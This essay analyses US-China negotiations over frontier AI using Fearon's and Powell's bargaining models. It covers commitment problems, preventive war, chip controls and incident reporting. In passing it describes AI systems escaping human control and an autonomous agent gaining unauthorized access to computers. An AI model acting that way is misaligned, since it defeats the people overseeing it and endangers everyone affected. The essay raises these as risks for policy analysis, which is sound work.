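# Negotiating over frontier AI: commitment, signals and the timing of concessions

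## What is being negotiated and how bargaining theory describes it

In negotiations over frontier AI, states bargain with each other, as do the companies that build the most capable AI systems, over how fast those systems advance, who gets the chips and which uses are off limits. The United States and China are the main parties. Their governments have discussed the dangers of AI at a high level since 2023 but have agreed on much less than outside experts propose. Political scientists analyze such bargaining with a model they first built to explain war. The model starts from what each side expects to happen if the talks fail.

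### Terms and parties

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single settled definition; *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and keep doing so. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that competitors must be greatly outmatched militarily.

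In September 2026, the White House announced that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). So when American officials speak of a super intelligence dialogue, they mean talks about AI in general, including systems already on sale.

The United States has a small lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not closely follow American ones.

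AI companies are also parties, though unusual ones. They cannot sign treaties, but they build and run the models, so a government that promises a limit has to be able to make its companies keep it. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, wrote that a real pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for developers to improve their models more slowly and blamed commercial incentives for making the risks worse.

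Other states matter mostly for what they host or whom they side with. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Data centers in third countries rent computing power to Chinese customers. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

### What the parties could trade

The most ambitious proposals would limit training, the computation that produces a model. The usual method is a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, defines as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so that inspectors must account for everything larger. Compute is normally measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),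 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. Neither government has taken up anything like it.

Chips are a more immediate bargaining tool, because Washington already controls their export. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the H200, a second-tier processor from the American firm Nvidia, remained the best chip China could buy under license, and that the administration had curtailed remote access to better ones. Bessent also mentioned "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who are trying to build their own supply. A government that would rather do without American chips will concede little to get them.

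Limits on military use have advanced furthest, at least on paper. In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, by Bessent's account, their presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have not agreed which operations count as major.

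Inspections help enforce the other terms, but admitting inspectors is also a concession in itself. The draft treaty relies on chip tracking and on challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another of a violation. The think tank IFP makes a less demanding proposal, recommending that Washington use its existing dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures now in case an agreement follows.

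Incident reporting requires the least of either side, but the parties still have to bargain over the threshold for reporting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report incidents.

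### The bargaining range

The standard model comes from *Rationalist explanations for war* by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in which two states, A and B, divide something whose total value is 1. A gets x and B gets 1 − x. In Fearon's illustration, x is the share of a territory that A controls. For AI, x has to stand for a package of chips, influence over the rules, and a share of whatever the technology brings. Here A is the side that both expect to grow stronger, and B is the side that fears this. The United States is A if its lead looks likely to widen, and China is A if it looks likely to overtake the United States.

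Suppose the talks fail. A then prevails with probability p and takes everything, or loses and gets nothing, so on average it can expect p. Failure also costs A an amount c_A, which brings its no-deal value down to p − c_A. B can expect 1 − p, less its own cost c_B. A therefore gains from any deal in which

x > p − c_A,

and B gains from any deal in which 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to

x < p + c_B.

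Every division between those two limits is better for both sides than failure. This is the bargaining range.

Suppose p = 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1. A's no-deal value is then 0.5 and B's is 0.3, so any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the stake is better for both than failure. The width of that range, 0.2, is the value that failure would destroy, because the stake is worth 1 and the two no-deal values add up to 0.8. The sides still disagree about which deal to make, since B gets most of that 0.2 in a deal at 0.55 and A gets most of it at 0.65. The model does not determine which deal they will choose.

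Fearon notes in passing that the costs in this arithmetic are relative to the stake, which matters a good deal for AI. The same money and damage count for less when the stake is larger. If the leaders of both countries came to believe that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, costs of 0.1 might fall to 0.01, and the range would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61. A deal would still exist, but a small error in either side's estimate of p could make them miss it. If A's cost stayed at 0.1 but B's were 0.3, the upper limit would rise to 0.9, and A could hold out for more.

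Fearon's result assumes that the stake can be divided, that neither side would rather toss a coin for all of it than take half for certain, and that p has a true value, even if the two sides estimate it differently.

### When failure means a race

In Fearon's article, the no-deal outcome is war. Failed talks between the United States and China could also lead to war, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over ostensibly harmless activity. They think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage of any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance. The most ordinary result of failed talks is that both countries keep building as fast as they can. If the no-deal outcome is a race instead of a war, the algebra still works with p as the chance that A comes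 out ahead, but the costs need rethinking.

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of an AI race: a rival may win it, it may start a war, and humans may lose control of the systems they build. The model already includes the first danger as the chance of losing. In a war each side mainly bears its own losses, but an AI system that escapes control threatens the state that lost the race as well as the one that built it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this a public cost and allow it to exceed the value of winning, since the loss could include human extinction. They put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%.

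As a rough illustration using their figure, a 15% chance of a disaster in which each side loses the value of the whole stake adds an expected loss of 0.15 to each side's cost of failure. In the numbers below, p stays at 0.6, the other costs stay at 0.1, and a deal is assumed to remove the danger completely.

| Who expects the shared loss | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Width of the range |
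|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Both sides | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Only A | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Only B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Shared danger therefore makes agreement easier to reach, as long as the agreement reduces the danger. Limits on training could greatly reduce the expected harm from accidents, whereas a deal that reassigns chips but leaves both countries training at full speed would change x without reducing that harm.

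The lower rows of the table show why disagreement about the danger matters. When only A believes in the danger, A's minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.35, while B concedes nothing extra. The more worried side will accept worse terms, so each government has a reason to look calmer than it is. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, and the Chinese side dismissed the concern as academic and turned to export controls. The Chinese officials may have been hiding their concern to bargain, or they may simply have thought the danger remote. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, thought they saw any American proposal for limits as a trap.

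Experts do not agree on the size of the danger either. The surveys that Roussel and colleagues rely on found that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Nobody can derive a figure of 15% from that spread, but the paper's result depends less on the exact number than on how much governments fear the outcome. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses in its own interest, without a treaty. If they fear it less, both would prefer a joint pause, but each worries about pausing alone. If they fear it less still, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to take advantage. The paper argues that the fear is growing and cites open letters and opinion polls, but these are weak evidence about the few leaders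 who would do the bargaining.

Another difference between a race and war is that war begins only if the talks fail, whereas in a race both countries are building while they negotiate. As a result, p and the costs can change from one meeting to the next.

### Fearon's puzzle

If failing to agree is costly, there is a range of deals that both sides would prefer to failure. Fearon asked why bargaining still fails in the case of war, which destroys things both sides could have kept by agreeing beforehand to the same final settlement. He found that most of the familiar explanations do not answer this question. It is not enough to show that each side expected to gain more from fighting than it would lose, because both could still have done better by settling.

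Critics of an AI moratorium often make an argument with the same gap. They say that each state does best by continuing development, whatever its rival does. That may explain why neither will stop alone, but it doesn't explain why the two cannot agree to slow down together, perhaps with concessions on chips or trade to balance the deal, when both would be better off.

Fearon defends two answers. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which the two sides cannot reach a deal they both prefer because at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

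He reaches these two by treating each state as a single rational actor. He sets aside leaders who misjudge the harm a war would do and leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer. This is a reasonable way to isolate a mechanism, but it is a slightly poor fit for AI, where companies can profit from a race whose accidents would harm everyone.

A third possible explanation for war is that the stakes are indivisible, which Fearon accepts in logic but finds less convincing in practice. Some prizes seem to allow no compromise, such as the Spanish throne, the immediate issue in the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually add money to an offer or link the dispute to another one, and in principle they can take turns or draw lots. Fearon mentions Mafia families that avoided war by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Delaney applies the framework to AI in *Will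 competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and agrees that this explanation is the weakest. A decisive strategic advantage seems indivisible because two rivals cannot both hold one over each other, but they can still divide the income and influence that would come with it, or agree that neither will seek it. Either government seems unlikely to accept a lottery over who builds superintelligence first, but Fearon would look for the reason in domestic politics before attributing it to the nature of the prize.

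## Why an expected shift in power can defeat a deal both sides prefer

The commitment problem is the harder of Fearon's two answers to deal with, because it remains even when both sides know everything about each other. B knows that A will be stronger tomorrow and will then want better terms. If B would lose enough by waiting, it does better to reject the deal and launch a preventive attack, which means using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

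### Fearon's condition

To show this, Fearon turns the single bargain into a repeated one. In every period A and B divide a stake of 1, and each values next period's stake at δ times today's, where δ lies between 0 and 1. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9. In each period A demands a share x, and B either accepts or fights. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner keeps the entire stake from then on. War is therefore worth

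(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c_B

to B, where c_B is a lump-sum cost in the same units as the stake. A's chance of winning is p1 today and rises to p2 from the next period onward, and both sides know it.

It is easiest to start with the second period. By then nothing more will change, so A has no reason to leave B more than the minimum that keeps it from fighting. A demands

x2 = p2 + c_B(1 − δ)

in every period, which leaves B with exactly the value of a war fought from its weakened position. In the first period, the most A can give B is the whole of that period's stake. Peace is therefore worth at most

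1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c_B]

to B, while war today is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c_B. B fights if war is worth more. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives the condition for war:

δp2 − p1 > c_B(1 − δ)².

The left side is roughly the growth in A's strength. The right side is B's cost of war, multiplied by a number that is usually very small. The cost counts for so little because keeping the peace today only delays it by one period. From the second period on, A's demands leave B no better off than if it had fought.

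With δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.4 and c_B = 2, war today is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to B. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8, A will be able to demand the entire stake from the next period on. B then fights, because the best it can get from peace is 1 today and nothing afterward. In the formula, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.02. If A's chance rises only to 0.45, B can expect to keep 0.35 in each later period, so peace can be worth up to 4.15. The left side is now 0.005, and the deal holds. The deal fails once p2 exceeds about 0.467, so a rise of just under seven percentage points is enough to defeat it, even though B's loss from fighting equals a fifth of everything there is to divide.

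Suppose A gave B the whole stake today and 0.4 of it in every later period. That deal would be worth 4.6 to B and 5.4 to A. If war also costs A 2, fighting is worth only 4 to B and 2 to A, so both would have preferred the deal. But once p has risen to 0.8, A can take B's 0.4 as well, and B can't stop it because war is by then worth nothing to B.

Here, B fears the peace it would have to accept later, which may not involve an attack. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that depended on oil. Similarly, a government worried about a rival's AI may be concerned about the terms on which it will have to trade, or about who will write the rules, without expecting an invasion.

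Better information does not necessarily prevent a war either, since A and B agree about p1, p2 and the costs, and B still fights. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks models based only on hidden information give an odd account of the 1930s. Britain was at first very unsure of Hitler's aims and made a series of concessions that might have satisfied an adversary with more limited aims. War came as that uncertainty shrank and the British government concluded that it could not accept what Hitler wanted in the east.

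### The cost of war between nuclear powers

If A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.8, B keeps the peace only if its cost of war, c_B, is at least 5, or half the value of the whole future stake. A's demand reaches 1, the most it can take, when c_B is 2. Above that, peace is still worth 1 to B while war is worth 6 − c_B, so peace is at least as good as war once c_B reaches 5. Solving the inequality without capping A's demand at 1 gives the wrong threshold of 32, more than three times the value of the whole future stake.

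A nuclear exchange could easily cause losses that large. On these numbers, the United States and China would not fight a deliberate all-out war to stop the other's AI program, even if one of them expected its rival's chances to double. This fits the doubts of Rendall and colleagues, who add that an attack might not eliminate the program. They also mention the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war when it feared the balance would turn against it.

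The model can cover such a case if c_B is an expected cost. Suppose that nuclear war would cost B 100, ten times the whole future stake, but that B has a more limited way to stop A which carries a 4% risk of nuclear war. The expected cost is 4, which is below the threshold of 5, so the option is worth taking if it is as likely to succeed as the war in the example and has few other costs. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that a serious conflict between nuclear powers is like an auction won by the side willing to run more risk, and that this willingness depends on how much each side cares as well as on how strong it is. Nuclear weapons therefore raise the cost of war and weaken the link between a lead in AI and the chance of winning. How much of that link remains depends on the technology.

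The side that is ahead may also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the notation used here, a country with a monopoly is B because it expects its rival to catch up.

### Powell's more general condition

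Fearon described three commitment problems that can lead to war, arising from a shift in power over time, an advantage to striking first, and bargaining over things that themselves confer power. Powell shows that all three share a mechanism. His condition requires only that each side can use its power to lock in some expected share of the future, that doing so is wasteful, and that the shares change over time. The no-deal outcome need not be war. Powell notes that existing models of coups, civil wars and governments that constrain their successors rely on the same mechanism.

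Let T be the value of the whole future stake, and let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B could each lock in by acting in period t. Today A can offer B at most the whole of one period's stake. For the future A can credibly offer no more than T − M_A(t+1), because it would take M_A(t+1) by force before accepting less. If the two together are worth less to B than M_B(t), B acts now. Rearranged, the condition is

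δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > T − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The right side is the surplus from agreement, which is what the parties would waste by using their power. The deal fails when A's strength grows by more than that surplus in one period.

Powell replaces the lump-sum cost with a fraction d of the stake that fighting destroys. This matters more than it may seem to. When the sides are very patient, the future is worth so much that any lump sum becomes trivial. With δ at 0.99 and c_B still at 2, Fearon's condition would predict war over a rise from 0.40 to 0.41. If fighting destroys a fraction of the stake, it stays costly however patient the sides are, and the condition for war between very patient states becomes

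Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in A's chance of prevailing.

| Fraction of the stake that fighting destroys | Increase in A's chance needed to defeat the deal |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 0.05 |
| 0.10 | more than 0.11 |
| 0.20 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.30 | more than 0.43 |
| 0.50 | impossible |

If A starts with a 0.4 chance of winning, that chance can rise by at most 0.6, so no shift can defeat the deal once fighting destroys 37.5% of the stake. This threshold is lower than the 50% in the earlier example, partly because Powell lets B make the offers, which leaves B better off after the shift. The exact figures depend on such choices and should not be taken very seriously. In both versions, a moderate loss from fighting is not enough to keep the peace, but a large enough loss is.

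This makes AI deals harder to reach when the alternative is a race. Racing destroys much less value than nuclear war would, so a smaller shift in power is enough to make a government prefer it. If racing wastes 10% of the stake and the winner keeps the prize, B will reject a deal that it expects to raise A's chance of winning by more than 11 points. A shared danger makes B more willing to accept a deal. If B believes in the 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues use, the expected waste rises to 23.5% and the shift needed to defeat the deal rises to about 31 points.

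First-strike advantages have the same effect even if neither country is growing. Suppose that A prevails with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if it is attacked. By continuing to talk, each side gives the other a chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power of 2f. For patient states the deal fails if 2f(1 − d) > d, the same condition as before with 2f in place of Δ. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, since the one who is shot can't retaliate. He doubts that this problem often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, he does not find them reasoning that one side would always want to strike whatever the diplomats agreed. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the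 bargaining range, making other difficulties more likely to close it.

A concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defense of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. According to Fearon, both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed. Chips are a similar concession because a country that receives them can train better models and bargain from a stronger position next time. The danger depends on how much each transfer shifts the balance, and Fearon later showed that a series of small concessions need not end in war.

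Powell treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem too. Drawing lots would settle who gets the prize, but nothing would force the loser to accept the result. A government that lost a draw over who may build superintelligence first would still have its data centers and could use them to build it anyway.

### Fast shifts and slow ones

Powell's condition compares the surplus with the growth in A's strength over a single period, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A rising state can compensate its rival only from what there is to divide at the time. If A becomes dominant within a year, it can hand over only that year's stake before B stops believing its promises. If the same rise takes fifty years, B can receive a large share for most of that time, and the years in which A could exploit B are too distant to matter much today.

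*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) showed that a long run of slower shifts can also lead to war, even when none of them would do so alone. A's future strength limits what it can credibly promise today, whether that strength arrives next year or in ten years. If A will be able to lock in a large amount ten periods from now, no agreement can leave it with less than that amount then. Even if B gets everything in the meantime, that may not be enough to make B prefer the agreement to war.

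Suppose δ is 0.99, so that the whole future stake is worth 100, and fighting destroys 20% of it. A's chance of prevailing starts at 0.4 and eventually reaches 0.9. At the start, A could lock in 32 by fighting and B could lock in 48, which leaves a surplus of 20. The table shows how much the amount A can lock in grows, after discounting, over one period and over the number of periods that makes this growth largest.

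| How A's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.9 | Largest growth over one period | Largest growth over any number of periods | Result with a surplus of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a single period | 39.3 | 39.3 | Deal fails |
| Over 10 periods, by 0.05 each | 3.6 | 33.1 | Deal fails |
| Over 50 periods, by 0.01 each | 0.5 | 11.6 | Deal holds |

B does better by fighting at the start of the ten-step rise, even though the rise seems harmless in a one-period comparison (3.6 is far below 20). If the sides were less patient, with δ at 0.9, the same ten steps would not defeat the deal, because the later steps would count too little in today's decision.

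Gradual AI progress can still defeat a deal, even if no single model gives either country a decisive lead. If each generation of models adds a little to A's advantage and B expects this to continue, B has to consider the whole expected shift. A deal that fails when A's rise takes 10 periods holds when the same rise takes 50. Agreements that slow both sides down may therefore do some good even if they cannot settle who will eventually be ahead.

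### When the rival can see the shift coming

So far we have assumed that A's rise happens without anyone choosing it, as when one economy grows faster than another. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts in power result from deliberate military investments. This changes the analysis because a government that chooses to invest can also be deterred from investing.

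Suppose A must decide whether to start a program that will raise its chance of prevailing next period, and B can see the decision before the program takes effect. If the resulting shift would be large enough to make B attack, A does not start, because it knows it would pay for the program and then have to fight before the program made it stronger. If the shift would be too small to make B attack, A goes ahead and B accepts it. There is no war in either case. Fearon's condition still determines when B would attack, but when it is met, the threat of attack deters A, so B does not need to carry it out.

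War becomes possible when B cannot be sure whether A is investing. If B trusted A, A would have every reason to build in secret and present B with an accomplished fact. But B can't attack every time it lacks proof, since A might have done nothing. In Debs and Monteiro's equilibrium, A sometimes invests secretly and B sometimes attacks on ambiguous evidence, so some attacks hit a country that was not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also find that the more effective a preventive war is, the more likely B is to launch one against a target that is not building anything.

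With the numbers from Fearon's model, a small suspicion may be enough to make B attack. War today is worth 4 to B. Suppose that A offers B the whole stake today. If A is not investing and its chance of winning a war stays at 0.4, accepting is worth 4.6 to B. If A has a secret program that will raise its chance to 0.8, accepting is worth only 1. B does better by fighting if it puts the probability of a secret program above one in six, so A could be attacked even if it has no such program and has offered the whole stake.

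AI falls somewhere between the two cases. Building a frontier model takes deliberate investment, and the data centers, chips and power supplies take time to assemble, so a rival has some warning. It is much harder to tell what developers are doing with the equipment. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. An inspector could therefore confirm that a data center exists without learning whether it is the kind of investment that worries B. A better training method could also make existing chips more productive, so there might be no new construction to see.

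AI investment also brings in money. A missile program has few non-military uses, so a government deterred from pursuing one gives up little besides military power. A government that stopped its AI companies from expanding would also give up income and growth, and B's threat would have to outweigh those too. In this respect AI is closer to the ordinary economic growth in the older models than Debs and Monteiro's argument might suggest.

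When both sides have nuclear weapons, visibility also helps B less than it appears to. If A knows that war would harm B too much for B to start one, A can invest openly and B will tolerate the result. This avoids war, but the shift in power still happens. Transparency can therefore prevent war between the United States and China without making either more willing to accept a deal that leaves the other free to grow stronger.

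### Why A cannot just promise to be moderate

A could promise not to use its new strength, but B would have no means of enforcing the promise. In the first example, A would have to leave B at least a third of the stake in every later period, on top of all of today's stake. A would gladly promise this today to avoid a war, but it would gain a third of the stake in every later period by breaking its promise.

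This problem can arise even if A is neither greedy nor dishonest. Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would support Slavic nationalism in the Balkans and so break up their empire. Russia could in principle have promised not to push that far, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat more assertive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever its original intentions. A change of government creates a similar problem, since the leaders who make a promise about AI may not be in office when it matters.

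B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would have no reason to attack in the first period. But A knows that when the second period comes, B will be better off giving in than fighting.

Public declarations do little to change this. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman consider public statements a relatively weak form of commitment, and argue that no realistic commitment between states can alter the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. They still see room for cooperation because they think both countries would be better off without a race to superintelligence. If A agrees, it has its own reason to comply, and B does not have to rely on A's promise. That would help more with an agreement not to build superintelligence at all than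 with one over chips or influence, where A can break its word without endangering itself.

A can do more by changing the balance itself. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so can save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make comparable gains, as an example of this. In the first example, A would have to hold its future chance of winning to about 0.46 instead of 0.8. It would give up a great deal but still be better off than in a war. A comparable arrangement for AI would depend on a government being able to share or cap what makes it strong without its rival suspecting that it has kept the important part back.

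### Whether leaders think this way

One objection to Fearon's model is that leaders do not solve its inequality before going to war. A more serious version is that if preventive reasoning rarely influences their decisions, the model may be correct and still explain very little.

The historical evidence is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. Fearon's own account of 1914 is closer to Levy's. German leaders were worried about Russia's growth, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria have its way against Serbia. Their worry made them more willing to risk a general war, without making them want one. In the case of AI, the theory should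 probably be used to explain, at most, why a government that expects to fall behind will take more chances in a crisis and be harder to satisfy in negotiations.

Leaders sometimes compare, fairly explicitly, the cost of deterring a rival indefinitely with the cost of fighting it once. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the expense of staying ready for instant retaliation indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment, though he did not start one. Powell models this as a separate mechanism, in which war can be rational without any shift in power if it costs less than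 guarding the status quo year after year. An AI race that neither side can win or safely leave could create the same temptation.

Leaders' beliefs about the technology matter at least as much as how they calculate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. If they expect p2 to be close to p1, they will not believe Fearon's condition is met and will not act on it. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control. A single striking demonstration might quickly end this calm by persuading a government that it had underestimated its rival for years. Its estimate of p2 would then jump much faster than the technology had advanced.

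Leaders also have interests that differ from their country's, which can make a deal harder to reach. In Powell's model, the faction in power decides whether to fight and expects that victory would help it stay in office. Suppose the country has a 60% chance of winning, war destroys 10% of the stake, and the faction out of power always receives a fifth of whatever the country gets. If the country acted as one, it would accept any share above 54%, and its rival would concede up to 64%. But suppose the ruling faction believes it has a 50% chance of keeping power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. It will then refuse any share below about 80%, which is more than its rival would concede, so no deal is possible. A leader who expected victory in an AI race to secure another term would have a similar reason to refuse terms that were good for the country.

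## Whether advanced AI would shift power that far

Whether an expected shift in power would defeat a deal over AI depends on how large and fast the shift is, how much the sides would lose by fighting over it, and what leaders believe about these factors. Experts disagree about all of them, most sharply about the size of the shift. Some expect superintelligence to make its owner dominant. Fearon, whose own theory predicts trouble when power shifts quickly, doubts that AI would shift power much between nuclear-armed states.

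### How a decisive advantage might arise

Delaney mentions three ways a country with superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its economy could outgrow the rest of the world's, it could invent and deploy weapons that nobody else can match, or it could undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. On nuclear retaliation, Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that lets nothing through. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists one more hoped-for capability, the power to manipulate a rival's political system.

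Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage. This is a personal judgment, with no past case to check it against. The nearest precedent is probably the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, and Fearon draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons.

### Fearon's case against it

In a 2025 chapter of the same collection, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons broke the link between wealth and conquest, because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a state like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but still can't safely invade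 it or make it stop building its own. Fearon expects the same limit to hold for a country whose economy AI had greatly enlarged. To overcome that limit, the country would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defense.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at roughly the same time. Nobody can rehearse this against the real target, and it depends on thousands of steps, any of which may go wrong. Fearon can't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success of something that can happen only once. The defender can also make the problem harder fairly cheaply by adding decoys and having its generals choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, so that an AI can't predict the plan before the order goes out. Cyberattacks on a rival's command systems might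 avoid the need to hit every weapon, but Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

He thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver bombs in other ways. It could smuggle small ones into its rival's cities in advance, as traffickers do with drugs, or release underwater drones near major ports. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses can't stop, apparently in part because it worried about American defenses.

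Production would also take time. If an AI designed a brilliant new weapon, people would still have to build the factories, train the forces and settle many small disputes between organizations with different goals. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever country reorganized its defense industry best, which may depend more on its government than on its AI.

If Fearon is right, no lead in AI would raise A's chance of prevailing, p, by much when B's survival is at stake. Neither Washington nor Beijing would then need to attack the other's AI program to survive.

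### Where Fearon's argument is weakest

The argument is strongest on invasion, but the United States and China are mainly bargaining over other things. No government would credibly threaten nuclear war over the price of chips, the wording of a technical standard or its share of the income from AI. Fearon limits his claim about coercion to matters important enough to the target, and his 1995 article used Kuwait to show how a state can gain great leverage over another without invading it. He also accepts that AI could help a country seize less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Power could therefore shift a good deal on most of the issues under negotiation, even if both countries remain impossible to conquer.

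A more serious weakness concerns timing. Fearon counts on production delays to slow the leader down, but the laggard also has to manufacture its decoys, hidden weapons and new submarines, and it has the worse AI. He concedes that lags could matter, and that if one side could find all of its rival's cyber intrusions while disabling the rival's command systems, its conventional forces could gain greatly in the short run, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. Even a temporary advantage is enough to create a commitment problem, because B may fear what A will demand in the second year even if B is confident of restoring its deterrent in five.

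Some of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A country that hid nuclear weapons in a rival's cities would restore its deterrent but also create new chances for accidents, theft and panic. A commentary from the legal think tank LawAI warns that countries would adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their nuclear threat if AI endangered it. Fearon agrees that the adjustment could be dangerous as well as expensive.

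He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. He considers such powers fanciful, and thinks that if we assume an AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, we have no way to compare policies. That is a fair criticism of how people argue, but it leaves open how persuasive a real system might become.

### How fast the shift might come

The main reason to expect a fast shift is that AI can do some of the research that improves AI. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. They also quote the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

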